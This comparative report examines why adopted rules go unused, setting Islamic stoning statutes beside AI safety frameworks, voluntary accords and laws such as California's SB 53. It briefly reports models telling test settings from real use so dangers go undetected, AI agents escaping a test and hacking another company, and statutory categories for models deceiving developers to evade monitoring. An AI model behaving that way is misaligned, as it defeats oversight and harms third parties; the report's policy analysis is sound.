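# Unused stoning laws and unenforced AI safety rules: how to tell whether an adopted rule will be applied

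## Stoning laws, AI safety rules and the ways a rule can go unused

Most schools of Islamic law prescribe stoning to death for sexual intercourse outside marriage when the offender is or has been married. Since the 1970s Pakistan, Iran, Sudan and several other states and provinces have written this penalty into their criminal law, and most of them have rarely or never carried it out. AI safety rules are much newer. They are the promises and laws under which companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, add safeguards and report serious incidents. No one yet knows how many of these rules will be applied, and the stoning laws offer more than forty years of experience with rules that remained law but went unused. This report compares how the two sets of rules work and does not judge the worth of either.

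### Hudud, zina and the source of the stoning penalty

Hudud (singular hadd) are offences in Islamic law for which most jurists believe scripture fixes the punishment. The word also refers to the punishments. According to *Crime and Punishment in Islamic Law* (Kamali, 2019), a survey of classical doctrine and modern codes, the Quran sets penalties for only four offences: adultery, theft, slanderous accusation and banditry. Later jurists expanded the list to six or seven, adding offences such as wine-drinking and apostasy.

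Zina is sexual intercourse outside marriage, whether or not either party is married to someone else. Ta'zir is punishment left to the judge or the legislature. It applies to lesser offences and to cases that resemble a hadd offence but do not meet the hadd standard of proof. Afghanistan's 1976 penal code, for instance, prescribed a long prison term for zina when doubt or some other obstacle ruled out the hadd penalty.

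The Quran does not mention stoning. Verse 24:2 prescribes a hundred lashes for "the adulterer and adulteress" and does not distinguish between the married and the unmarried. Stoning comes from hadith, the reports of what the Prophet said and did. In the best-known hadith on stoning, a man called Ma'iz came to the Prophet and confessed to adultery. The Prophet turned his face away and told him to go and repent. He ordered the stoning only after Ma'iz had confessed four times and been asked whether he was drunk or insane.

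Most Sunni and Shia jurists reconcile the verse with the reports by treating the reports as narrowing a general rule, so that lashes apply to people who have never married and stoning applies to the rest. Jurists of the Hanafi school, one of the four Sunni schools, call it a partial repeal of the verse. Kamali thinks their argument is stronger, because he does not see death as a special case of flogging. Two early movements, the Kharijites and the Mu'tazila, rejected stoning altogether. The dates matter because the verse may have replaced stoning if the Prophet's stonings came before it. When someone asked Ibn Abi Awfa, one of the Prophet's companions, which came first, he said he did not know.

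The old dispute affects modern statutes because it makes the penalty hard to remove. A legislator who accepts the majority view cannot drop stoning without appearing to overrule the Prophet. Kamali describes governments that shy away from enforcing hudud because the punishments are so severe, and parliamentarians, judges and jurists who are unwilling to depart from precedent. This reluctance both to enforce the penalty and to repeal it is enough to leave it in the statute unused.

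The disuse began before modern states. Bahman Khodadadi's introduction to the Journal of Islamic Law's *Moratoriums on Islamic Criminal Punishments* (2025) cites the legal scholar Khaled Abou El Fadl's view that hudud punishments "were hardly ever implemented in Islamic legal history". His main explanation is that jurists made the conditions of proof practically impossible to fulfil. They also had a maxim, the doubt canon, that required judges to avoid a hadd punishment wherever there was doubt. This is a sweeping claim about many centuries and many courts, but if it is even roughly right, the modern statutes adopted a penalty that jurists had already made very hard to impose.

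### Where the penalty became statute

A hudud statute is a modern state law that enacts hudud offences and punishments. Peters (2006), a standard history of Islamic criminal law, names Iran, Pakistan, Sudan and northern Nigeria as places that reintroduced Islamic criminal law in place of western codes. *Towards comparative conclusions on the role of sharia in national law* (Otto 2010), which compares twelve countries, dates the main wave of adoption to 1972–1985. It finds no second wave as strong, though several provinces and small states adopted such laws later.

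| Place | Hudud statute | Stoning still in the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 1979, Hudood Ordinances | Yes |
| Iran | 1982, replaced by later codes, most recently in 2013 | Yes |
| Mauritania | 1983, Criminal Code | Yes |
| Sudan | 1983, replaced by the Criminal Act of 1991 | Yes |
| Kelantan (Malaysia) | 1993, state enactment | Yes, though it has never taken effect |
| Northern Nigeria | 2000–2002, codes of twelve states | Yes |
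| Brunei | 2013, introduced in phases | Yes |
| Aceh (Indonesia) | 2014 | No, legislators removed it before ratification |

Iran's 2013 code prescribes stoning, although Kamali, a specialist, takes it to omit the penalty. An earlier version did omit it. The Guardian Council, which vets Iranian legislation for conformity with Islamic law, objected in September 2012, and parliament put the penalty back, according to the Iran Human Rights Documentation Center (IHRDC 2014). Article 225 of the code, in IHRDC's translation, makes stoning the hadd punishment for married offenders. Where stoning "is not possible", the court may propose hanging or a hundred lashes instead, depending on how the offence was proved, and the head of the judiciary must approve.

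Iran has stoned people, and so have the Taliban in Afghanistan. In most places with stoning laws, though, the disuse is limited to stoning by the state. Other hadd penalties may still be applied. In August 2026 the authorities in Aceh publicly caned two women and two men a hundred times each for extramarital sex, according to Ynet's *Four people receive 100 lashes for extramarital sex in Indonesia* (2026). People may also carry out stonings without the state's authority. Pakistan has not officially stoned anyone in recent decades, but in 2013 a tribal court with no legal authority sentenced Arifa Bibi, a mother of two, and her relatives stoned her to death.

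### Three kinds of AI safety rule

The AI rules come in three legal forms, and the form decides who can change the rule and who can enforce it.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, write the most detailed rules themselves. Each company's safety framework is a published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Many frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or halt. The company names a danger, such as a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and decides what level of ability would be too much. It then tests each new model and acts if the model reaches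 that level or if the tests cannot rule out that it has.

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. So AI rules, like stoning laws, do not always go unused. But the companies chose to act, and a framework alone gives no outsider the power to make them.

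Voluntary accords with governments add a second party. At the Seoul summit of May 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks that say which risks they would treat as intolerable. If a company breaks its promise, a government can complain in public, but the accord gives it no penalty to impose. Statutes do carry penalties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and report certain incidents. Bengio and colleagues describe most risk management in the industry as still voluntary, with only a few jurisdictions beginning to turn some practices into legal duties.

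A hudud statute is closest in legal form to SB 53. A safety framework differs from both because the company that wrote it also runs the tests, judges the results and can revise the text without a legislature's approval.

### Five ways of going unused

Unused rules look much alike from outside, because each is in force but has rarely or never been applied. The causes differ, however, and support different forecasts. A rule can go unused because no occasion arises, because its trigger cannot be met, because nobody applies it, because someone has suspended it, or because someone rewrites it before it constrains anyone. An occasion is an event to which the rule was meant to apply, whether or not anyone applied it. The trigger is the set of conditions that must hold before the rule applies. The later checks follow this list, once the reasons for adopting the rule are clear.

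A rule may be sound even if no occasion to apply it has arisen. If no model has come near a capability threshold, the absence of a halt is no evidence of what the developer would do at the threshold. A rule may also prevent the situations it covers. Defenders of hudud argue that the punishments deter, and a punishment that deterred everyone would never be carried out. This is hard to test for zina (extramarital sex) because the conduct is private, but it is very unlikely to have stopped in Mauritania when the code came into force. Similarly, a developer can stay below a threshold by training its models to be less capable in the dangerous field. The rule has then worked, but there is no record of its being applied.

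Sometimes the situation a rule was written for arises, but the rule goes unused because its conditions for application are not met. The hadd penalty for zina ordinarily requires four eyewitnesses or a confession, and few couples provide either. AI safety rules that take effect at a capability threshold depend on tests to show that a model has reached it. Bengio and colleagues warn that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. Jurists made the conditions for stoning hard to meet because they wanted judges to avoid the punishment. No AI developer has said it wants its tests to miss dangerous models, but if they do, the safety rule also goes unused.

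Sometimes a rule could apply, but officials don't apply it. According to Kamali, Afghan judges have rarely imposed hudud punishments, mainly because of their severity. In northern Nigeria the police are a federal force with both Muslim and non-Muslim officers, and Muslim vigilante groups have cited the force's real or perceived laxity as a reason for enforcing the codes themselves. When such inaction becomes settled practice, the rule has lapsed. It is still in force on paper, but nobody applies it any longer to the cases it covers, or nobody ever did. Mauritania's hudud punishments are a clear example. Its courts applied some of them for a short period in the 1980s, and Kamali finds no enforcement since. The danger of inaction is easy to see with an AI safety framework, because the company that must apply the rule also bears the cost of delaying or cancelling a model.

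A moratorium, unlike mere inaction, is an official decision to stop applying a rule while its text stays in force, and whoever declares it can usually withdraw it. Iran's judiciary suspended stoning in 2002 without changing the law. By Otto's account, stonings resumed after a new conservative government took office in 2005, though amputations were more common. An AI company could likewise exempt a particular model from its safety framework without changing the published text, and someone reading that text would not see the exemption.

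Finally, the people in charge can change a rule's text before anyone has to obey it. Aceh's provincial parliament voted for stoning in 2009. The governor, Irwandi Yusuf, objected that the penalty would disturb the province's peace and upset foreign investors, and after long negotiations the version ratified in 2014 kept flogging but left out stoning. That change took five years and a public dispute, whereas a company can revise its safety framework in an afternoon. Twelve frameworks were "published or updated" in 2025, but only comparing the old and new versions would show whether the updates made the rules stricter or looser.

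These causes can follow one another in the history of a single law. Sudan's courts ordered between 96 and 120 amputations in the nineteen months after President Nimeiri introduced the hudud statute in September 1983. When he fell in April 1985, the new government suspended them. General Omar al-Bashir seized power in June 1989, a day before the elected government was due to vote on rescinding the laws. He kept the official freeze at first, though judges were unofficially advised to prefer Islamic law, and in 1991 he enacted a new code. Article 146 of that code still prescribes stoning, and trial courts still impose it. Appeal courts have overturned several such sentences over the past decade, according to FIDH's *Amal, a young woman sentenced to stoning in Sudan*. ACJPS's *Sudanese courts sentence two women to death by stoning* records the latest reversal, on 24 February 2026, when three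 appeal judges unanimously found that a court in Blue Nile State had failed to follow proper procedure.

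## Finding out why the rule was adopted

Legislators may pass a law because they want officials to apply it, or because passing it is useful in itself. A symbolic statute is one they pass mainly for the message its adoption sends, with little intention of applying it or few means to do so. Its supporters get most of what they wanted when it passes, so they have little reason to spend money or take risks on it afterwards. Motives are hard to observe, and most people who adopt a rule have several. It is easier to find out who gained from the rule, and whether the gain came with adoption or depended on someone applying it.

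### What people gain from adopting a rule

From 1919 to 1933 the United States Constitution banned the making and sale of alcohol. The sociologist Joseph Gusfield studied the movement behind the ban in *Symbolic Crusade* (1963). Many of its supporters were native-born, rural, middle-class Protestants who felt they were losing status as Catholic immigrants filled the cities. The two groups disagreed about drinking, so a national ban showed publicly whose way of life counted as respectable. Supporters could enjoy that victory even while their neighbours drank. Gusfield's theory explains why people may fight hard for a law and then care little about enforcement. Such laws can still be enforced, though, and federal agents arrested many thousands of people under the ban.

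The political scientist Murray Edelman argued in *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960) that a statute regulating business reassures people who are not organised that someone has the danger under control, so they stop watching. Organised groups, which keep watching, can then obtain more from the government than they could have without the statute. Econlib's *a must read* (2010), a blog post on Edelman, quotes his example of the Federal Communications Commission, which stressed public service most emphatically when it allowed ownership in an area to become more concentrated. If Edelman is right, a regulated industry may have good reason to welcome a rule.

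Norway's Housemaid Law of 1948 was a bargain of this sort. It limited domestic servants' working day to ten hours and gave them overtime pay, regular time off and the right to a written contract. In 1950, when the law had been in force for about a year, Vilhelm Aubert, Torstein Eckhoff and Knut Sveri interviewed 221 maids and 218 housewives who employed maids in Oslo. According to *Lovers virkning*, a Norwegian thesis chapter on the effects of laws, they asked each maid 165 questions and each housewife 136. They based the questions on the law's text, so that the answers would show whether a household was breaking it.

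In about half of the households the maid worked more than ten hours a day. Only a small minority had written contracts, although either side could demand one. A fifth of the maids had no fixed Sundays off. Eighteen per cent of the people interviewed had never heard of the law, and a third of the maids could not name a single provision. The researchers found practically no link between knowing the law and following it. Because the law was new at the time of this study, Eckhoff led a similar one six years later in Bergen, Trondheim and Stavanger. The results were much the same, except that people who knew the rules now followed them somewhat more often. Neither survey could show how long the maids would have worked without the law.

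The study also set off a debate about what the legislators had wanted. The law appeared to protect maids but lacked effective enforcement, so both supporters and opponents of protection could accept it. The legal sociologist John Griffiths argues that rules work mostly through the people present. In a quiet train compartment, for example, passengers point to the sign when someone talks and seldom need the conductor. A maid alone in her employer's house could not easily invoke the law in the same way.

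Organisations can also adopt rules for show. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, and often keep those structures separate from the daily work. This earns outsiders' trust without changing the work. These organisations tend to avoid inspection, which would expose the gap. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, applies the idea to companies that use AI, with examples such as advisory committees that cannot veto anything and governance staff who have no part in operational decisions. He predicts that heavier regulation will produce more of these structures and less real control. The paper offers no data, and it mainly concerns banks, hospitals and other organisations that buy AI. Still, readers of a safety framework can use its central distinction, between governance structures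 and real control, to ask whether the framework's committee has the power to stop a release.

### Symbolic laws that deceive nobody

Fernández Blanco (2025) argues in *Symbolic Legislation, Efficacy, Effectiveness and Legislative Error* that not every unused law was meant to deceive the public. All laws are symbolic to some degree. She calls a law predominantly symbolic if it fails in practice and also has a second meaning that at least part of the community values. Failing in practice may mean that people do not comply, that courts do not apply the law, or that it does not achieve its purpose. Her definition does not depend on what the legislators intended, so it can include laws that they wanted to work but designed badly.

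She also warns against judging a law by its penalties alone. In her example, a restaurant owner who knows about the smoking ban usually complies for other reasons, such as consideration for her staff, but when she is badly tempted, only the ban stops her. The ban is working even though no inspector ever fines her.

Sometimes a government intends from the start that a law will rarely be used. Prospect's *Symbolic laws* describes a British bill against religious hatred that the government drafted on the assumption that the authorities would rarely, if ever, use it. Muslim representatives had lobbied hard for the bill, and the government wanted to show that it took their concerns seriously. People outside government also support laws to show where they stand. Schwitters (2016), in *How Law Matters*, observes that evidence of a law's failure hardly sways these supporters. He adds that a law's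 symbolic side can also strengthen compliance, especially when the state has the power to enforce the law.

The objection matters a great deal for hudud, because a devout legislator may believe that God requires the law to include stoning and also requires judges to avoid imposing it wherever there is doubt. Such a legislator can sincerely vote for the penalty while hoping that no court ever orders it. Sincerity is therefore a poor guide to whether a rule will be used.

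### Who wanted the hudud statutes

Pakistan and Sudan adopted their statutes under General Zia-ul-Haq and General Nimeiri, who had both taken power by force. In both countries, development policies had disappointed people, the ruling elite's reputation had suffered, and religious scholars and tribal chiefs were pressing the government. Otto writes that both generals sensed that Islamisation could give them legitimacy.

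Zia had overthrown an elected prime minister in 1977, and he proclaimed the Hudood Ordinances on 10 February 1979. Public lashings began almost at once, but the government initially discouraged amputations. In *The Hudood Laws of Pakistan*, Wasti (2003) criticises the ordinances as a believing Muslim who thinks Pakistan was not ready for them. Zia seems to have believed that religious courts were the best way to bring justice to villagers, who had little access to English-style courts. Wasti, drawing on the historian Lawrence Ziring, considers that belief sincere, and he also describes how the programme became a political tool as its failures mounted.

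Pakistan's courts could not carry it out because the plan called for at least two scholars of Islamic jurisprudence in each jurisdiction, and the country did not have enough of them. Someone proposed bringing in judges from other Muslim countries, but the government dropped the idea because foreigners would not have understood Pakistani society well enough to judge fairly.

Zia died in 1988, but the ordinances remained law. Benazir Bhutto later led two left-of-centre governments that neither repealed nor amended them. Wasti attributes this to her coalitions' dependence on religious parties, even though those parties usually did badly in elections. A small party that can bring down a government may be able to prevent a law's repeal without being able to make judges and police apply it.

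Nimeiri had ruled Sudan for fourteen years when he introduced his hudud statute in 1983. A small group of lawyers drafted the new laws within weeks. By adopting them, he took over the main demand of Sudan's Islamists, who were at different times his opponents and his allies. He had also become more religious during the 1970s, so conviction may have played a part. He went on to apply the laws, although announcing them would have been enough to get credit for Islamising the law. In 1984 he set up special courts to try cases quickly under emergency powers, and amputations followed. Public punishments made the new order more visible than a printed code could. A ruler who adopts a law for show may therefore apply it for the same reason, at least while doing so helps him.

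In northern Nigeria the pressure came from voters. Ahmad Sani promised sharia when he ran for governor of Zamfara State in 1999, in the elections that ended military rule, and he announced the new system that October. Large crowds welcomed it, and many people hoped sharia courts would be faster and less corrupt than the existing ones. The presidency had just passed to Olusegun Obasanjo, a Christian from the south, and the codes affirmed the standing of the Muslim north much as Prohibition had affirmed that of rural Protestants. Eleven more states followed, some under reluctant governors. In Kano, Rabiu Kwankwaso gave way to public pressure and adopted sharia, but he lost the 2003 election to Ibrahim Shekarau, who promised to take it more seriously. Voters could easily see whether a governor had signed a code and how warmly he spoke of it, and they probably cared much less whether any court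 had ordered a stoning.

People who support sharia do not necessarily support stoning. Otto cites Gallup surveys that found widespread support for sharia in Muslim countries, along with clear majorities for giving women the same legal rights as men. Politicians have to decide what a demand for sharia means, and adopting hudud punishments is among the most visible ways to respond.

The Malaysian state of Kelantan could adopt stoning at little risk because the enactment could not take effect unless federal law changed. The Islamic party PAS had governed the state since 1990 but was in opposition nationally. UMNO, which led the federal government, competed with PAS for Malay Muslim voters. When the state assembly passed the hudud enactment in 1993, UMNO had to choose between helping PAS and appearing to obstruct God's law, and PAS gained either way. However, PAS had wanted an Islamic state for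 decades, including years when the demand won it few seats, so it did not take up the cause just for this dispute.

Brunei's Sultan, Hassanal Bolkiah, did not have to win elections. He announced the Syariah Penal Code in October 2013 and presented it as the fulfilment of a duty to God. The code also suited his position, because Brunei's official ideology, Malay Islamic Monarchy, joins loyalty to the ruler with loyalty to Islam, and a monarch who enacts God's penalties strengthens both. The backlash came from abroad. Celebrities called for a boycott of his hotels when the stoning provision took effect in April 2019, and within weeks he said that Brunei's existing moratorium on executions covered the new code.

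For all these adopters, religious duty and political advantage at first favored the same choice, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. The two diverged when the punishments began to do political harm. Zia's government then held back on amputations, and the Sultan held back on executions. A cynic would have done the same, but so might a believer who took the doubt canon seriously.

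### Who wanted the AI rules

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised President Biden that they would have their models tested before release, partly by outsiders, and would protect the models' weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. ChatGPT had been out for eight months, and Congress was holding hearings but had no law close to passing. The promises let the White House show that it had acted without a vote in Congress, and they let the companies show that they were responsible and help shape the first rules for their industry. The companies have kept the promises unevenly.

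The Seoul commitments of May 2024, which sixteen companies signed at first, went further in one respect, by requiring signatories to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The companies could still decide what their frameworks would require. Conviction was probably a motive here too. People at Anthropic and OpenAI had warned about dangerous AI for years, and both companies had already published frameworks in 2023.

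California tried to go beyond promises with Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required frontier developers to assess whether their models could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure. It would also have required them to be able to shut their models down and to pay for an outside audit every year. The local news site Mission Local reports that eight members of Congress from California urged Governor Gavin Newsom to reject the bill and called the dangers it addressed hypothetical. According to the San Francisco Public Press, 165 companies and organisations registered opposition. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it covered only the largest models and could therefore give the public a false sense of security. Edelman had made the same complaint about regulation in general, but SB 1047 had unusually strong means of enforcement.

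In his veto message Newsom also announced a working group of AI experts. In June 2025 the group called for transparency requirements and protection for whistleblowers, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Wiener based SB 53 on its advice. His office said the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments", meaning the safety promises that companies had already made. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* said the bill would require a handful of powerful companies to publish policies that most of them already shared, and then follow them. The duty to follow them was the larger change, because a company that broke its own published policy would now be breaking the law.

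The San Francisco Public Press traced how lawmakers weakened the bill in the last weeks before the vote. The July draft required companies to report the theft or unauthorised modification of model weights if it could create a safety risk. After an amendment on 5 September, they had to report it only if someone was injured or killed. The maximum fine for a catastrophic event fell from $10 million to $1 million. Lawmakers also removed the outside audits that the working group had recommended and reduced the number of employees who qualified for whistleblower protection. However, they lowered the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50, which made the bill stricter.

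Wiener's spokesman said the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and researchers. When the newspaper asked who had made particular edits, the senator's staff declined to answer. The Assembly then passed the bill 57 to 7, and the Senate passed it 29 to 8.

Industry opposition to SB 53 weakened but did not disappear. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it became law. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* quotes Meta calling it "a positive step" and OpenAI saying it was "pleased", while trade groups whose members included some of these companies urged a veto. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. In the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), he said the law protected communities and let the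 AI industry keep growing.

This looks much like the bargain over Norwegian housemaids. Supporters got a safety law, and opponents got one without audits and with much smaller fines. But SB 53 kept some means of enforcement, and it can serve a purpose even if the state never fines anyone. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a sponsor of the bill, calls transparency rules "evidence-generating policy", because lawmakers who do not yet know what harms to expect can use the reports to write better rules. That is a fair defence as long as the reports arrive. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face, and a state official told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered it. Nobody can check that, but the law that legislators settled for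 in 2025 did leave out an event they badly wanted to know about a year later.

The next national step, again voluntary, came on 29 September 2026, when AI companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI in general). The companies and the administration both had something to gain from reassuring the public after the Hugging Face attack, and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for slower development. But the accord also involves specific commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. California had dropped outside audits, among other provisions, from SB 53.

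### Signs that someone expected to apply the rule

People who intend to apply a rule have to arrange for staff, money to pay them, a procedure and a start date, which people who only want to announce the rule can ignore. Most of these arrangements leave traces in public documents, so a reader can look for them without guessing at anyone's motives.

| Rule | Who was to apply it | Procedure | Date |
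|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, 1979 | Courts, with too few judges trained in Islamic law | New religious courts added to the existing system | In force at once |
| Sudan, 1983 | Special courts from 1984 | Quick trials under emergency powers | In force at once |
| Brunei, 2013 | Sharia courts | Procedure code not ready until 2018 | In phases, with stoning from April 2019 |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Each company | Each company writes its own | Framework due by February 2025 |
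| SB 53, 2025 | Office of Emergency Services takes reports, Attorney General enforces | Incident reports within 15 days | In force from January 2026 |
| White House accord, 2026 | Company safety teams and outside auditors | Minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 | Teams and auditors by 31 December 2026 |

A lack of staff or procedure is strong evidence that a rule will go unused, at least for a while. Brunei's Sultan could not bring the stoning provision into force until his officials had written a code of procedure, which took more than four years. Having staff and procedure in place is weaker evidence that a rule will be used. Brunei finished its code, but the Sultan announced the moratorium a month after the penalty took effect. Sudan's special courts made punishment possible, but they depended on a ruler who fell from power in 1985.

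A deadline is useful only if it requires someone to do something that outsiders can see. Outsiders could check whether a company had published a framework by the day of the French summit. They can also check the White House accord's year-end deadline by asking a company to name its auditor. But meeting a deadline for adopting a document doesn't show that anyone will act on it. To judge that, it helps to know what a named official must do next and whether that official answers to the people the rule would burden. SB 53 does better on this test than the voluntary accords do, because the Attorney General does not work for an AI company. The law also directs the California Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, so at least one agency has to keep reviewing it.

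Earlier drafts often show more about why a rule was adopted than the final text does. In negotiations, a bill's supporters give up auditors, fines and reporting duties, but rarely its title or stated aims, because those are what they will announce. A reader can compare an early draft with the adopted version to see which provisions were removed, then check whether the bill's opponents stopped objecting after that.

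## Testing whether the conditions for using the rule can be met

A rule may have staff, a procedure and a start date and still go unused because real events almost never meet its conditions. A reader can often discover this before any case arises by listing the conditions in the rule's text. Some conditions are alternatives, and each gives officials another way to apply the rule. Others must all be met at once, so each makes the rule harder to apply. Enough of these can make a rule almost impossible to apply, even if each one looks reasonable.

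### Proving zina

In classical Islamic law, a judge can impose the hadd penalty for zina (extramarital sex) if four eyewitnesses testify or the accused confesses. One school also accepts pregnancy as evidence, and the schools disagree about many of the details. Peters sets out these rules in his history of Islamic criminal law.

The witnesses must be sane adult men, and if the accused is a Muslim, they must be Muslims. Each needs a reputation for upright conduct, which the judge has to check. Pakistan's 1979 ordinance kept this requirement, so the court must be satisfied that the witnesses are truthful and abstain from major sins. Shia law allows some of the witnesses to be women, and Iran's 2013 code accepts three men and two women in a stoning case.

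All four witnesses must have seen penetration itself, not just a couple undressed in bed. Jurists compared what the witness must have seen to a stick going into a jar of kohl, the eye cosmetic. The accounts have to agree on the time and place, and most schools want all the witnesses to testify in the same session. Hanafi jurists also reject testimony that comes late, usually after more than a month. It is hard to imagine how four men of good character would come to watch such an act together unless the couple had sex in public.

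Witnesses also risk punishment by coming forward. Verse 24:4 of the Quran prescribes eighty lashes for anyone who accuses a chaste woman of zina and cannot produce four witnesses, and it bars the accuser from testifying again. Most jurists apply this to the witnesses themselves if fewer than four give adequate testimony, so each witness's safety depends on what the other three say. In the best-known case, from the 630s, three men testified before the caliph Umar that they had seen al-Mughira ibn Shu'ba, the governor of Basra, having sex with a woman who was not his wife. The fourth man, Ziyad, had seen the two together but would not swear to the act. Umar had the first three flogged, and al-Mughira went free.

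A separate procedure applies when a husband accuses his wife of adultery. He swears four times that he is telling the truth and then calls God's curse on himself if he is lying. She can avoid punishment by swearing a matching oath that he is lying. The marriage then ends, and neither faces the hadd penalty.

Confession is the easier route, at least on paper. Maliki and Shafi'i jurists accept a single confession, while Hanafi, Hanbali and Shia jurists require four. But the accused can usually retract a confession at any time, even during the stoning. Jurists trace this to the story of Ma'iz, who confessed four times to the Prophet. He ran when the stones began to hit him, and the crowd caught and killed him. The Prophet is said to have asked why they had not let him go. Pakistan's ordinance likewise stops the hadd penalty if a person convicted only by confession retracts before the sentence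 has been fully carried out. In Iran a retraction ends the death sentence, but the court then orders a hundred lashes.

A court that has established zina can order stoning only if the offender counts as married. In Sunni law this means a sane adult who has consummated a valid marriage, and some schools add that the person must be a Muslim. Divorce does not remove this status, so a woman whose marriage ended years ago can still face stoning. Shia jurists are more lenient and require that the offender had a spouse available at the time. Iran's code exempts people who could not have sex with their spouse because of travel, prison or certain illnesses.

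The doubt canon applies in addition to all these rules, and jurists gave "doubt" a much wider meaning than uncertainty about what happened. It could cover a bridegroom whose relatives had brought him the wrong woman on his wedding night, or a couple whose marriage was valid in one school and void in another, because the jurists' disagreement itself created doubt. Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, even exempted a man who had paid a woman for sex, because the payment resembled a dower, though his two leading pupils disagreed.

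### Whether jurists meant to prevent the punishment

Khaled Abou El Fadl thinks the result was deliberate. Khodadadi's introduction in the Journal of Islamic Law quotes him as saying that classical jurists knew courts should avoid hudud punishments as far as possible. Where the rules of proof did not prevent punishment, he writes, jurists accepted so many mitigating factors that only an offender determined to suffer the penalty would receive it.

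Intisar Rabb, a legal historian at Harvard, reaches a similar conclusion in *Doubt in Islamic Law* (2015). She traces the doubt canon to the practice of early judges and jurists, and argues that later scholars came to treat it as a saying of the Prophet. The canon let jurists limit how much violence rulers could inflict in God's name while still affirming penalties they believed no human could repeal.

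Some jurists rejected the canon altogether. Ibn Hazm, who wrote in eleventh-century Spain, denied that the Prophet had ever said it. He also thought it made no sense, because a judge may not punish an unproven offence anyway and has no right to withhold a penalty that God commanded for a proven one. Many jurists who accepted strict rules of proof still wanted courts to apply the penalties whenever the proof was there. Khodadadi lists Shia authorities, from al-Mufid, who died in 1022, to Ayatollah Khomeini, who held that hudud should be applied even in the absence of the Imam, the leader whose return Shia Muslims await. Khodadadi thinks many of today's defenders of hudud act from religious duty, with no political motive.

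The rules of proof may also have had a different purpose. Asifa Quraishi, in *Her Honor* (1997), an article on Pakistan's rape laws, argues that a crime that requires four eyewitnesses is in effect a crime of public indecency. On her reading, the rules protect privacy and reputation, and the offence the Quran punishes is rare. This is a more natural reading of the Quran's words than the idea that nobody was ever supposed to suffer the penalty. But it fits less well with the doubt canon, which can excuse an offender no matter how many people saw the act.

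A court that follows the rules will rarely order a stoning, so a forecast depends little on which of these scholars is right. Their disagreement matters more to anyone who wants to change the rules, because people tend to defend an obstacle they think someone put there for a good reason.

### Pregnancy as evidence in northern Nigeria

The Maliki school, the main school in northern Nigeria, accepts an unmarried woman's pregnancy as evidence of zina. Its founder, Malik ibn Anas, recorded a sermon in which Umar named pregnancy alongside witnesses and confession as grounds for stoning. Most jurists in the other Sunni schools disagree, because the possibility that the woman was raped is enough to create doubt.

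Using pregnancy as evidence removes nearly every obstacle in the classical proof. No one needs to have seen the act, so no witness risks eighty lashes. The accused does not have to confess, and she cannot retract a pregnancy as she could a confession. The burden of proof also shifts to her, since Maliki jurists traditionally expected a woman who said she had been raped to show some sign of it, such as having cried out for help.

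In October 2001 a court in Sokoto State sentenced Safiyatu Hussaini to death by stoning, and in March 2002 a court in Katsina State did the same to Amina Lawal. Both women had divorced and then had a child, but Maliki law still counted them as married for the purpose of the penalty. Their pregnancies had brought them to court, and the courts also relied on statements that they treated as confessions. Each woman named a man as the father, and both men denied it. The courts let the men go because pregnancy could not serve as evidence against them and nobody had four witnesses.

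Maliki doctrine offers a defence. Its jurists believed that a foetus could "sleep" in the womb, so a pregnancy might last four or five years and a divorced woman's child could be her former husband's. The trial judges did not acquit the women on this ground, although appeal courts later freed both of them.

These cases show why a rule should not be judged by its hardest condition. Someone who had read only about the four-witness requirement would have predicted that no Nigerian court could convict anyone. One easy alternative is enough to make a rule usable, though in this case it could be used only against women.

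### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53's reporting rule also applies if any one of four kinds of event occurs. Each counts as a "critical safety incident", which a frontier developer must report to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

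| Event | Harm that must have occurred |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | Harm resulting from it |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but several other conditions apply |

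Each row depends on further definitions. A frontier model is one its developer trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

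New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats it word for word, and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* copies it too, including the list of exceptions, such as harm from information that was already public. If the definition is too narrow, all three states will have the same problem.

The laws differ in how sure a developer has to be. California's deadline starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. New York's deadline is only 72 hours, and it starts as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that such an incident has occurred. Under New York's law, a developer can't wait until it is certain, but it still needs a reasonable belief that every condition in the definition is met.

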